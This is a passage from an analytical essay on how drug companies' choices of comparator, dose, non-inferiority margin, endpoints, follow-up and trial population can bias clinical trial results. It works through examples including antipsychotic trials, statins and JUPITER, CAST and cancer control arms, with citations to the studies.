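Selection could produce the suspicious-looking rise for industry, since drugs that reach phase III should do better if companies drop those that fail in phase II. The researchers matched phase II trials with later phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition, and estimated how the chance of continuing rose with the strength of the early result. They then gave the promising phase II results more weight to predict the phase III results that selection alone would produce.

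For the ten largest companies, selection explained about 85% of the rise, and the remaining 3.4 percentage points could be chance. For smaller companies, it explained only 29%, leaving 18.4 points. Smaller companies more often continued with drugs that had weaker early results, yet reported more phase III successes than those results predicted. The number of their phase III results also rose abruptly at the threshold for significance, which Adda and colleagues say suggests that some failures were concealed. They suggest that smaller companies may have more to gain from misreporting and less reputation to lose.

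This is the best evidence that companies succeed partly by testing better drugs. It depends on the assumption that a drug's phase III test statistic will on average match the one from a similar phase II trial. Larger trials tend to raise the statistic for a drug that works, while drugs chosen after a lucky early result tend to have a lower one in the next trial, so the prediction could be too low or too high. Selection between phases also doesn't explain why industry was already 11 points ahead in phase II.

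Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, later found that the abrupt increase at the threshold appeared only in trials without advance registration. The difference remained after they controlled for the sponsor and for whether a trial was blinded or had a monitoring committee. A committee therefore does not seem to substitute for registration, although careful sponsors may be more likely to register.

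### Why the estimates differ

The studies measure different things, but the difference in scale alone does not explain their disagreement. In Oostrom's comparisons between two active antidepressants, an average of 64.7% of patients improved on the sponsored drug and 59.7% on the other. Without sponsorship, the figures were 56.7% and 58.3%. These averages convert to a ratio of odds ratios of about 0.76, where a value below 1 again means a larger benefit in funded trials. The conversion is rough, but it suggests a considerably larger effect than the 0.88 or 0.90 found across medicine.

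Psychiatry may be unusually open to bias, because rating a patient's depression leaves a doctor more room for judgement than a laboratory test does. Many of the trials also predated trial registration, and the antidepressant gap is based only on published results. A review that includes unpublished trials would show a smaller difference.

The way researchers classify funding may also matter. Oostrom asked which drug the sponsor wanted to win. Researchers in the broader studies usually asked whether a trial had commercial funding, which does not distinguish between the manufacturers when a trial compares two companies' drugs. If each company's trials favour its own drug, the biases can cancel out.

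All these methods also need independent trials for comparison, and many drugs have hardly any. Among antidepressants without generic versions yet, Oostrom found no pair of drugs whose funding varied between trials. In a set of heart and circulation trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* reports a ratio of 1.01, but only 12% of the trials had no industry funding, so the analysis could easily have missed an effect. As Bero noted at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), comparing trials by funder cannot reveal bias when manufacturers have sponsored all of them. The drugs affected will often be the newest, which are still under patent and have the most money at stake.

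### What a fixed comparator hides

Even a perfect comparison within each question would miss bias in the choice of question. Suppose the heart-failure company runs four trials against half a dose of the older drug. In each, 20 of 100 patients on the new drug are hospitalized, compared with 30 of 100 on the half dose. Universities run four trials against the full dose and find that 20 of 100 are hospitalized in both arms. One more university trial uses the half dose and gets the same result as the company did.

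The company has won four trials out of four and the universities one out of five. But when researchers compare only trials that tested the same dose, the company's half-dose trials and the university's half-dose trial have identical odds ratios, so the ratio between them is exactly 1. The full-dose trials drop out of the calculation because no company ran one. Researchers can correctly conclude from this comparison that nobody distorted an answer, but they cannot tell from it that the company avoided the question doctors most needed answered.

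Oostrom's online appendix contains evidence that sponsors choose weaker comparators. For a given drug, the comparators in sponsored trials were on average 0.13 standard deviations less effective than those in other trials. Holding the pair of drugs fixed removes that difference by construction. Letting the comparator vary raises the estimated sponsor effect only from 0.171 to 0.177, so weaker comparators may not have widened the margins much in this sample. But a margin over the weakest arm is a poor measure of the harm, because a drug can beat a placebo comfortably and still be worse than the treatment a patient would otherwise have received.

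The 0.17 figure also excludes any advantage a sponsor gained by choosing a flattering endpoint, because Oostrom used one standard outcome for each type of drug, whatever outcome the company had emphasised. It does include the effect of hiding whole trials, which a company can do only after seeing their results.

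## Comparator choice: what the product is tested against

Studies that hold the comparator fixed cannot show whether it was fair, and Oostrom's data suggest that sponsors tend to pick weaker comparators. A company has several ways to choose a comparator that favors its product. The patients who get the comparator are called the control arm.

| Choice | How it helps the product |
|---|---|
| Placebo, although an effective treatment exists | The product only has to beat no treatment, and may still be worse than what patients would otherwise take |
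| A weak rival | The product beats one of the poorer drugs on the market and never meets the best one |
| A rival at too low a dose | The rival works less well than it could, so the product looks more effective |
| A rival at too high a dose | The rival causes more side effects than it needs to, so the product looks safer |
| An outdated standard of care | Patients in the control arm get what good doctors used to prescribe |
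| A generous margin in a non-inferiority trial | The product can be clearly worse than the rival and still pass |

The comparator affects a trial's result, whoever funds the trial. *Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl, 2012) examined 1,035 US studies of high-priority conditions that entered the public registry between 2007 and 2010. Only 231 (22%) compared the new treatment with an active comparator. The rest used a placebo or had no control group. Among the studies with results, the new treatment did well in 8 of 23 with an active comparator and in 66 of 84 without one. The numbers are small, but the gap remained after adjusting for the main funder.

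### Two drugs that each beat the other

Suppose drugs A and B are equally good. Each helps 50% of patients at full dose and 40% at half dose. Each maker runs a trial of its own drug at full dose against the other's at half dose, with 400 patients in each arm.

| Trial | Sponsor's drug, full dose | Rival, half dose | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's maker | A helps 50% | B helps 40% | A wins by 10 points |
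| B's maker | B helps 50% | A helps 40% | B wins by 10 points |

With trials of this size, each company has about an 80% chance of a statistically significant win. Both trials are sound, and the ten-point difference is real. A doctor who reads both articles will find opposite conclusions about whether A or B is better, and neither article mentions that at full dose it makes no difference which one the patient takes.

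An ideal monitoring committee would find nothing wrong in either trial and would rightly recommend continuing it, or perhaps stopping it early for success. The sponsor didn't need interim results to choose the rival's dose, and an AI developer can likewise choose the baseline for a safety test without them.

### Antipsychotics in a circle

Something similar seems to have happened with the newer antipsychotics, schizophrenia drugs that rival companies brought to market one after another. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) collected 42 reports of trials that compared these drugs directly. Manufacturers had paid for the trials in 32 of the reports, 30 of which had an abstract. Two doctors read the 30 abstracts with the drugs' names and doses masked, and rated which drug each abstract favoured.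 In 27 of them, it was the sponsor's drug.

When different companies sponsored trials comparing the same two drugs, each sponsor's own drug tended to win. Of 21 reports on five such pairs, only three were unfavorable to the sponsor.

Two of the researchers then read the full reports to look for an explanation, and doses were a recurring problem. By the mid-1990s, studies had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement disorders without extra benefit. Risperidone's maker used 2 to 6 mg in its trials. Competitors' trials consistently used more, sometimes allowing up to 12 mg, and one trial against ziprasidone ruled out the 4 mg dose. Rival companies' trials often set the dose of olanzapine too low, capping it at 15 mg although 20 mg was the most effective dose.

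How quickly patients reach the full dose also matters. Doctors have to raise risperidone in steps but can start olanzapine at the full dose. In a short trial, a slow increase leaves risperidone less time to work, while a fast one causes more side effects. Readers can also seldom tell from the reports whether the trial excluded patients for whom the rival drug had already failed. There may have been many such patients, because risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs were tested against it.

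Heres and colleagues call this analysis speculative, because only rerunning a trial without the suspected bias could show whether the bias had changed the result. They considered most of the problems subtle and did not think the sponsors had set out to mislead. Some of the high doses followed the manufacturer's own package insert. A company can easily end up with a dose range that favors its drug without anyone planning to cheat.

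There is better evidence that dose can determine which drug comes out ahead. In *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, which covers 78 studies with 13,558 participants, clozapine was superior to risperidone at clozapine doses above 400 mg a day. Patients on clozapine averaged less than that in several of the trials that Heres and colleagues criticised. The meta-analysis also produced a ranking instead of a circle, with olanzapine ahead of risperidone and risperidone ahead of quetiapine.

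Two members of the 2006 team later found much less bias in the measured results than the abstracts had suggested. Leucht, Siafis and colleagues (2024), in *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs*, found that in blinded trials sponsored drugs were on average no better than their rivals on overall symptoms (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.04), but had a very small advantage on symptoms such as emotional withdrawal. The clearest difference was in side effects. Patients on the sponsor's drug less often needed medicine for movement disorders (odds ratio 1.83 in the sponsor's favour, interval 1.43 to 2.34).

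That pattern fits rival drugs being given at too high a dose better than at too low a dose, but many of the rivals were older drugs known for causing movement disorders. The team also excluded fixed doses below an expert-agreed target, which would have removed some of the unfair comparisons. Even so, the finding suggests that the 27 abstracts were favourable more because of which results their authors emphasised than because of differences in how well the drugs appeared to work.

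### Statins and the company that paid

In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007) examined 192 trials from 1999 to 2005 that compared a statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, with another drug, usually another statin. When both drugs were statins, the researchers called the newer one the test drug and asked whether the trial favoured it.

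Trials with declared industry funding did not clearly differ from the rest, perhaps because rival companies' biases cancelled out. Among the 95 industry-funded trials, however, the odds of a favourable result were 20 times as high when the test drug's own maker was the funder (interval 4.4 to 93), and the odds of a favourable conclusion were 35 times as high (7 to 168). These figures are adjusted for other features, such as trial size and quality of blinding.

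If 20% of the trials funded by other companies favoured the test drug, an odds ratio of 20 would mean that 83% of the trials funded by the drug's maker did. At the low end of the interval, the figure would still be 52%.

The statin study is weaker evidence about how the companies won. Bero and colleagues did not themselves assess the doses. They cite a separate review of 42 trials, almost all of which compared non-equivalent doses, but unequal doses can favour either side. Unpublished failures could also produce the same odds ratios. Pearce, Raman and Turner (2015), in *Randomised trials in context*, warn against overgeneralising about industry bias and give statin trials as their example.

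### Why rivals seldom share a trial

If the makers of A and B designed a trial together, neither would accept a half dose of its own drug, but such trials are rare. In *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015) took a random half of the trials published in 2011 and found 319 that compared active treatments in at least 100 patients. The treatments belonged to different companies in 249 of these, but two companies jointly paid to test their own drugs against each other in only three.

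*Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* reports the same preference in an earlier set of 577 trials. The 15 companies with the most registered trials all strongly preferred to be the only industry sponsor, or even to own every product in the trial.

Companies funded 182 of the 319 trials in the 2011 sample, which included 82% of the patients. The new treatment did well in 83% of the company-funded trials, compared with 59% of those funded only by non-profit bodies. This may be partly because companies more often used a design in which the new treatment doesn't have to be shown to be better than its comparator.

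### Non-inferiority trials

An ordinary trial tests whether a new drug works better than the comparator. Sometimes nobody expects it to work better, but it would still be worth having because it is safer, cheaper or easier to take. Its maker then needs to show that it works about as well. Failing to find a difference does not show this, because a trial with very few patients will rarely find a difference between any two drugs.

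To deal with this, researchers running a non-inferiority trial set a margin in advance, the largest loss of benefit they will accept. The new drug passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than the margin. Suppose the older drug helps 50% of patients, the new one helps 48%, and each arm has 800 patients. The difference is −2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to +3. If the margin is ten points, the new drug passes because the whole interval lies above −10. With a five-point margin, it would fail on the same data because the interval extends below −5.

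A wide margin also makes the trial cheaper. If the two drugs are in fact equally good, the number of patients needed in each arm for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *M*²

where *p* is the share of patients each drug helps and *M* is the margin. When *p* is 50%, this gives:

| Margin | Patients in each arm |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
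| 20 points | about 100 |

Doubling the non-inferiority margin cuts the number of patients a trial needs to a quarter, but it also makes a worse drug more likely to pass. With 400 patients in each arm and a margin of 20 percentage points, a drug that helps 40% of patients has about an 80% chance of passing as non-inferior to one that helps 50%.

Heres and colleagues found two antipsychotic trials with a margin they considered hard to defend. A drug could pass with just over 60% of the rival's effect, measured as the fall in patients' symptom scores. Some of that fall would probably have happened on a placebo too. If scores fell by 20 points on the rival and would have fallen by 10 on a placebo, the trial would only have to show a fall of at least about 12 on the new drug. The new drug could pass with only about a fifth of the rival's advantage over a placebo. One of the two was the ziprasidone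 trial that had excluded 4 mg of risperidone, so it had both a lenient margin and a questionable dose.

In the 2011 sample, 55 of the 57 company-funded trials with a non-inferiority or equivalence design had favourable results. The high success rate is partly due to the design, which counts it as a success if the product is about as good as its comparator. But the odds of a favourable result were still 2.8 times as high with industry funding after Flacco and colleagues adjusted for design and size. They say nobody can yet tell how much of this difference comes from better drugs or more rigorous trials, and how much from favourable designs or unpublished failures.

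### Control arms in cancer trials

An outdated comparator does the most direct harm when the disease is lethal. The Declaration of Helsinki, an international code of ethics for medical research, calls for testing new treatments against the best proven ones where these exist. In *Analysis of Control Arm Quality in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2019), Talal Hilal, Vinay Prasad and colleagues checked how often the trials behind new cancer drugs met this standard.

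One study examined the 143 cancer drug approvals that the FDA granted between January 2013 and July 2018, excluding 48 based on studies without a control arm. For each remaining trial, the researchers used the literature and treatment guidelines from one year before enrolment began to decide what patients should have received. Of the 95 remaining approvals, 16 (17%) depended on a trial with a suboptimal control arm. In 11 of these 16 trials, the control arm used a drug already known to be inferior to an available alternative, or did not allow combinations of drugs. In four others, the protocol restricted the doctors' choice of treatment, excluding an active one.

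Hilal, Gonzalez-Velez and Prasad (2020), in *Limitations in Clinical Trials Leading to Anticancer Drug Approvals*, examined 187 trials behind approvals from mid-2014 to mid-2019. According to University of Mississippi Medical Center's *Most cancer drug trials need better design* (2020), 25% of the randomised trials in that study had a suboptimal control arm. The two studies overlap by four years, so the higher figure may reflect how the researchers counted and judged the trials as much as any real change. For multiple myeloma alone, *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials* cites a figure of 7 out of 49 US trials.

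More recent papers have examined particular trials, several of them in prostate cancer. In 2024, *Design issues with lutetium-177 PSMA-617 registration studies* cited a finding that a third of randomised trials in urinary and genital cancers had suboptimal control arms, and argued that a newer trial had the same problem. In late 2025, *Twelve mutations, three trials, and five different labels* criticised trials in which some control patients who had already taken one hormone-blocking drug were given another of the same type.

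The latest of these papers, *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026), concerns two widely used drugs, abiraterone and enzalutamide. Companies first tested them against a placebo in men whose cancer had progressed after chemotherapy, although modestly effective treatments were available. The paper treats that choice as debatable but argues that it probably exaggerated the gain in survival, though by how much is unclear because many placebo patients later received other treatment. For the trials in men who had not yet had chemotherapy, the paper calls a placebo inappropriate.

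### Reasons for an imperfect comparator

Sponsors have legitimate reasons for some of these choices. Regulators often ask for a placebo arm, because when two active drugs do equally well, the trial alone may not show whether both worked or neither did. A company seeking approval usually has to show that its drug works, not that it is the best one available. For some diseases, there is no active treatment to compare it with. In 33 of the 78 cases covered by *Results of health technology assessments of orphan drugs in Germany*, a study of drugs for rare diseases, the only alternative was supportive care or watchful waiting. Proof of added benefit was almost twice as likely in those comparisons as in comparisons with an active treatment, so even a legitimate choice of comparator makes a large difference to the result.

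The standard of care also varies between countries. Friends of Cancer Research's *Multi-Regional Clinical Trials* (2025) attributes this to differences in approvals, guidelines, clinical practice and what health systems will pay for, and notes that the standard is often a range of acceptable treatments. This variation could justify some of the 16 suboptimal control arms, because 15 of those trials were international, but it does not help an American doctor who has to use the results. LUNGevity's *The Distribution of NSCLC Early Phase Clinical Trial Sites* (2026) describes a July 2025 meeting of FDA advisers about a drug whose two main trials had drawn fewer than 5% of their patients from the United States. The agency questioned whether the results applied there, since the comparator regimens were not standard care in the country.

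Standards of care also change during a trial. *Next-generation synthetic trials in hematology with generative artificial intelligence* (2026) calls this a frequent problem in cancer trials, as regulators approve new treatments and doctors reclassify patients' risk. Patients in control arms can also do better than the sponsor expected. *Comparator Event Rates, Baseline Activity, and Operational Selection Pressure* (2026) cites a finding that this happened in 43% of the late-stage cancer trials that researchers could assess, and links such results partly to improving care.

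Neither point overturns the 2019 findings. Hilal, Prasad and colleagues judged control arms by the standard of care in the year before enrolment, so they did not fault sponsors for leaving out treatments that arrived later. A control arm can also do better than planned and still fall short of the best care.

### Comparisons that no manufacturer pays for

A public funder can commission a trial comparing two drugs when neither manufacturer wants to run it. The best-known example is CATIE (Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness), which the US National Institutes of Health funded. It compared four of the newer antipsychotics (olanzapine, quetiapine, risperidone and ziprasidone) with perphenazine, a much older drug. The main measure was how long patients stayed on their assigned drug, whatever their reason for stopping.

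Lieberman, Stroup and McEvoy reported the main results in 2005. Most patients in every group stopped taking their assigned drug. Patients on olanzapine were the least likely to stop, but they gained more weight and had larger rises in blood sugar and blood fats. Perphenazine appeared about as effective as the other three new drugs, a finding that makers of new antipsychotics would have had little reason to pay for.

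The arguments about dose continued after CATIE. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* reports the criticism that olanzapine won because its patients took a relatively high dose, averaging 20.1 mg a day. The equivalent dose of ziprasidone would have been 160 mg, but patients on it averaged 112.8 mg, or 30% less. Patients on perphenazine averaged only 20.8 mg, though doctors had once commonly prescribed 36 to 64 mg. An independent team can therefore get the doses wrong too, but it has no product to favour, so its mistakes should not consistently help the same company.

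Public money can also pay for trials with little commercial appeal, such as those testing whether patients could manage with less treatment. A company whose revenue depends on patients taking its drug has little reason to run such a trial. SWOG's *In Cancer Trials, Federal & Industry Sponsors Play Complementary Roles* summarises an August 2026 study in which US trials with federal support were more likely than industry trials to test less treatment.

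Cost is the main obstacle to publicly funded comparisons. Heres and colleagues doubted that public funds could cover all the comparisons doctors need. The nine non-industry trials in their review were small, with between 9 and 113 patients in each group. They proposed cheaper safeguards for the trials that companies run. A sponsor could ask the rival drug's manufacturer to suggest its dose range and the schedule for reaching it, or take advice from outside experts and name them in the report. Regulators could also check the protocol for obvious flaws before the trial begins.

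## Endpoint choice: what is measured, in whom and for how long

Even if the heart-failure company tests its drug against the best rival at the right dose, it still has to decide what to measure. It could count deaths or days in hospital, or measure a hormone that rises in the blood when the heart is under strain. It also decides which patients to enrol, how long to follow them and how to ask about side effects. Like the choice of comparator, these decisions are made before anyone enrols, so the firewall does not cover them.

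### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as a laboratory value or a scan, that stands in for something patients feel or die from. Blood pressure stands in for strokes, and cholesterol for heart attacks. Surrogates allow shorter, smaller and cheaper trials. *Scoping and targeted reviews to support development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions* sets out the assumption behind them, that a treatment's effect on the surrogate fully captures its effect on the outcome that matters to patients.

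This is a strong assumption. People with high cholesterol have more heart attacks, but that alone doesn't make cholesterol a good surrogate for every drug. A drug could lower cholesterol but harm the heart in some other way, and it would still look successful in a trial that measured only cholesterol.

After a heart attack, the damaged heart often produces extra beats, which can turn into a fatal rhythm. The heart-rhythm drugs flecainide and encainide suppress these beats, so doctors had reason to expect them to prevent deaths too. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987, two years after the FDA had approved flecainide for another rhythm disorder. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the results for 755 patients on one of the two drugs and 743 on placebo. Over an average of ten months, the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (interval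 1.6 to 4.5), and the risk of death from a rhythm disturbance was 3.6 times as high (1.7 to 7.9).

*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs did suppress the extra beats. A trial with extra beats as its endpoint would therefore have succeeded. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that the history of these drugs is a case of massive sponsorship bias.

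### Why the committee could see the deaths

Monitoring worked in CAST. An interim analysis in 1989 revealed the excess deaths, and the patients stopped taking both drugs. A second trial, which tested a third drug, also ended early because more patients were dying on that drug.

But the committee could find the excess only because CAST's designers had set out to count deaths, and so had enrolled enough patients and followed them for long enough. Suppose that 4% of patients die within ten months on placebo and 10% on the drug, which is again a ratio of 2.5. A company then runs a one-month trial, with 50 patients in each arm, to see whether the drug suppresses extra beats. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the expected number of deaths is 0.2 on placebo and 0.5 on the drug, and about half of such trials would have no deaths at all. Even a committee that saw every death would have no grounds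 for stopping the trial.

The choice of patients also limits what CAST can show. Every patient had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result to other heart conditions without direct evidence. A narrow trial population can thus make a drug look worse, as well as better, than it is for other patients.

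### Surrogates and company money

In *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017) compared 509 two-arm trials published in three leading medical journals between 2013 and September 2015. They calculated odds ratios for a good outcome, so a figure above 1 favours the new treatment, unlike in the earlier ratios of odds ratios.

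| Who paid | Surrogate outcomes | Clinical outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| For-profit only | 3.72 (2.53 to 5.51) | 1.50 (1.40 to 1.61) |
| Both | 1.57 (1.26 to 1.95) | 1.27 (1.16 to 1.34) |
| Nonprofit only | 1.62 (1.46 to 1.76) | 1.27 (1.19 to 1.37) |

If half of the control patients have a good outcome, an odds ratio of 3.72 means that 79% of patients on the new treatment do, while 1.62 means 62%. The corresponding figures for clinical outcomes are 60% and 56%, so the gap between company and nonprofit trials is much wider for surrogate outcomes.

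However, for-profit trials did not use surrogate endpoints much more often than nonprofit trials did. The rates were 26% and 20%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among trials that used surrogates, the size of the benefit differed between the two groups.

The comparison can't show why, because the trials covered different drugs, diseases and comparators. A company may honestly get a very large effect on a surrogate if, for instance, its drug clears a virus from almost everyone's blood. The study also didn't compare surrogate and clinical outcomes for the same drug, so it can't show whether the impressive laboratory results led to better health. Where a trial's main outcome was a continuous measurement, such as blood pressure, the researchers used a yes-or-no secondary outcome instead, so the endpoint they analysed was not always the one the sponsor had put first.

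Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado also report that funding made no difference to clinical outcomes in drug trials, and take this as evidence against the idea that companies have better drugs. Their figures don't support this well. The odds ratio for clinical outcomes was 1.55 (1.43 to 1.67) in for-profit drug trials and 1.29 (1.18 to 1.43) in nonprofit ones. A standard test based on those intervals gives a p-value of about 0.004, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. For surrogate outcomes, the odds ratios were 4.10 and 1.66, with a p-value of about 0.003 on the same test. The gap is larger for surrogate outcomes but probably exists for both.

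A more recent overview, *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers*, found that industry funded 75% of the trials and that only a third had overall survival as a main endpoint. Many cancer trials instead measure how long patients live before their disease gets worse, which according to the overview is very often not a valid surrogate for survival. Industry funding was more common in both breast and lung cancer than in gastrointestinal cancer, yet half of the lung cancer trials used survival as a main endpoint and only 12% of the breast cancer trials did. The type of cancer therefore seems to affect the choice of endpoint a great deal, whoever funds the trial. Breast cancer patients often live for years, so trials that measure survival take longer.

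### Composite endpoints

A composite endpoint counts a patient as soon as any one of several events happens. The heart-failure company might combine death, heart attack and an urgent clinic visit. With 1,000 patients in each arm, the first events could look like this:

| First event | New drug | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 50 | 50 |
| Heart attack | 50 | 50 |
| Urgent clinic visit | 100 | 160 |
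| Any of these | 200 | 260 |

The company can truthfully report that its drug reduced "death, heart attack or urgent clinic visits" by 23%, a difference much larger than chance would plausibly explain. The whole benefit comes from the clinic visits, which are also the easiest of these events to influence because a doctor decides whether a patient needs to be seen.

A trial with a composite endpoint can be smaller or shorter because it records more events, and a drug may well prevent several related problems. *Rosuvastatin to Prevent Vascular Events in Men and Women* (Ridker, Danielson and colleagues, 2008) reports the JUPITER trial, in which the more serious parts of the composite also improved. The trial compared the statin rosuvastatin with a placebo in 17,802 apparently healthy people, and AstraZeneca, the drug's maker, paid for it. The endpoint combined heart attack, stroke, death from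 cardiovascular causes, procedures to open or bypass arteries, and hospital stays for unstable angina (worsening chest pain).

On rosuvastatin, 142 people had one of these events, against 251 on placebo. More than half of them had one of the milder events, a procedure or a hospital stay for angina (76 and 143). But heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, counted separately, fell by the same proportion as the milder events, 47%.

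Even so, a composite endpoint provides little evidence about its rarest component. Subtracting the nonfatal heart attacks and strokes from the totals leaves 12 people in each arm who had a fatal heart attack or stroke. That is too few to show whether rosuvastatin prevented such deaths, although deaths from all causes were lower among people taking it (198 against 247).

### Length of follow-up

A short trial favours a product if its benefits come early and its harms come late. Statins largely show the opposite pattern. Reith, Baigent and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms*, found that almost all the extra muscle complaints came in the first year. They cite earlier results in which statins reduced major vascular events by 9% in the first year and by 24% in each later year. A one-year trial would therefore make statins look worse than a longer trial would.

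The committee itself can shorten a trial. In JUPITER, the benefit crossed the stopping boundary at the first planned check, and in March 2008 the committee recommended ending the trial after a median of 1.9 years. The decision was defensible, since people on placebo were having more heart attacks and strokes, but it left less time for slow harms to appear. Ridker and colleagues acknowledge that side effects might become more common with longer treatment. They found no such increase among people treated for four years or more, but only about 6% of participants had been in the trial that long.

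### Who gets into the trial

Some trials begin with a run-in, a period before patients are assigned to an arm. If everyone takes the new drug during the run-in, those who tolerate it badly can drop out before the comparison starts. Suppose 1,000 people take the heart-failure drug for a month and 100 leave because of dizziness. The company randomises the other 900, and 2% in each arm then report dizziness. The company can accurately report no difference between the arms, but about one in ten patients who start the drug will get dizzy.

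In JUPITER, everyone took a placebo during the four-week run-in, and only people who took more than 80% of their tablets entered the trial. This selected people who took pills reliably, but it could not remove those who reacted badly to rosuvastatin. The trial did exclude anyone who had ever taken a cholesterol-lowering drug, including anyone who had stopped a statin because of side effects.

To check whether run-ins had hidden muscle problems, Reith and colleagues compared statin trials that had an active run-in, a placebo run-in or no run-in. The relative increase in muscle complaints during the first year did not appear to differ between these groups. This is reassuring for statins, but they added the comparison after planning the main analysis. They also point out that most of the trials enrolled people before statins were in common use, when few people would have known that they tolerated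 statins badly.

The result is different in people who have already had trouble with a statin. *Intolerance upon statin rechallenge* pooled seven trials in which such people took either a statin or a placebo without knowing which. Of those on the statin, 36% could not tolerate the treatment, compared with 26% of those on placebo. Most of the intolerance would have occurred without the drug, but the excess of 10 percentage points is much larger than in the general statin trials.

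JUPITER enrolled only people with high levels of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, so it could not show whether testing for the protein identified the people who would benefit. The study chair, who wrote the protocol, was a co-inventor on patents for using such markers in heart disease. His hospital held the patents and had licensed them to AstraZeneca and a diagnostics company. Ridker and colleagues say that people with low levels have so few heart attacks and strokes that including them would have been infeasible, and that an earlier trial had found no sign of benefit in them. They may be right, but a company selling the test would have had little reason to fund the comparison.

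### Counting muscle pain

How researchers record harms can matter as much as which patients they enrol. Some wait for participants to mention a problem, while others ask about each symptom. In the trials that Reith and colleagues pooled, the share of participants reporting muscle pain or weakness in the first year ranged from 1.0% to 60.5%, mainly because some researchers asked about symptoms much more actively than others.

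Blinded trials and observational studies also define muscle problems differently. NEJM Journal Watch reports that myopathy, meaning muscle symptoms with a large rise in the enzyme creatine kinase, generally affects fewer than 0.2% of statin users a year in blinded trials. In observational studies, as many as a fifth of users report muscle pain or weakness. Neither figure is wrong, but the second covers a broader range of symptoms and includes pain that statins did not cause.

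In an article for the James Lind Library, Tom Jefferson, a critic of the statin evidence, argues that JUPITER's protocol defined the cardiovascular endpoints in detail but did not specifically define other possible harms. He says Ridker and colleagues were referring only to serious weakness when they wrote that the groups did not differ in muscle weakness. He also criticises the researchers who pool statin trials for not checking the original definitions, severity scales and case report forms.

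He is right that the definition matters, but the published article is more open than this suggests. It reports muscle weakness, stiffness or pain in 16.0% of people on rosuvastatin and 15.4% on placebo, so it did not count only serious cases. The researchers also asked about side effects in structured interviews. The article reports ten cases of myopathy, a much narrower category, on rosuvastatin and nine on placebo. It does not give the criteria for either category.

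For the broader category, the difference is about 5 extra people per 1,000, with an interval from roughly 5 fewer to 16 more. JUPITER found no significant difference but could not rule out a modest increase in muscle pain.

Reith and colleagues, with public and charitable funding, gave the most detailed reply in defence of the trials. They obtained individual participants' records from 19 blinded trials comparing a statin with a placebo, including JUPITER, and information on how each trial had recorded side effects.

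| Definition | Statin | Placebo | Rate ratio | Extra cases per 1,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any muscle pain or weakness | 27.1% | 26.6% | 1.03 | 11 in the first year, then about none |
| Myopathy | 0.08% | 0.04% | 1.74 | 0.08 |

Statins raise the rate of muscle problems only slightly under the broad definition and nearly double it under the narrow one, but the broad definition captures far more extra cases because the narrow one covers something very rare. A sponsor that wanted to play down muscle problems could quote the small ratio from the first row or the small number of cases from the second.

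Reith and colleagues concluded that the statin caused only about one in 15 of the muscle complaints that people on it reported in the first year. They found no sign that the ratio depended on how actively a trial's staff had asked about symptoms. This is good evidence against the charge that poor recording hid a large relative risk, but it is less helpful for estimating the absolute number of extra cases. The first-year relative increase of 7% adds fewer than one case per 1,000 people if 1% report symptoms on placebo, but about 40 if 60% do. The figure of 11 is an average over very different ways of asking. The researchers also say it is unclear why the ratio stayed the same, since they would have expected the extra unrelated complaints to pull it towards 1.

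JUPITER's diabetes results show the same problem within a single trial. Doctors reported new diabetes in 270 people on rosuvastatin and 216 on placebo, a statistically significant difference. Fasting blood sugar was the same in both groups, and a separate test of average blood sugar over the preceding months was very slightly higher on the drug. Ridker and colleagues said the excess could be chance and called for further study. If they had planned to record only fasting blood sugar, they would have found no difference between the groups.

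The same collaboration has since extended its defence to other side effects. Science Media Centre Spain's *Statins cause almost none of the side effects listed* (2026) summarises its finding that the blinded trials support only four of the 66 side effects on statin labels. The *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (2026) notes that the labels rely mainly on studies without randomisation or blinding. Blinded trials are better evidence on cause than those studies, but pooling them cannot recover symptoms that the trials did not record.

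### Changing an endpoint without seeing the results

Researchers sometimes have to change a definition partway through a study. Reith and colleagues had planned to count a case of myopathy only if creatine kinase was more than ten times the normal limit. Few of the trials' records of muscle pain included that measurement, so they decided to count any event recorded as myopathy or its most severe form. They made the change before they knew who had taken a statin, so they could not have based the choice on whether it made statins look safer in those records.

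Until unblinding, the results firewall also keeps a sponsor from basing mid-trial changes on the trial's results. But the sponsor can still base a new endpoint on what it has learned from its other studies, just as it could when it chose the first one.

JUPITER's firewall was stricter than usual. AstraZeneca collected the data, but an academic statistician analysed them, and the company did not see unblinded results until the researchers had submitted their article. These safeguards did not affect who could enter the trial or how its staff defined muscle harm, because those decisions came first.

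### Regulators' review before the trial

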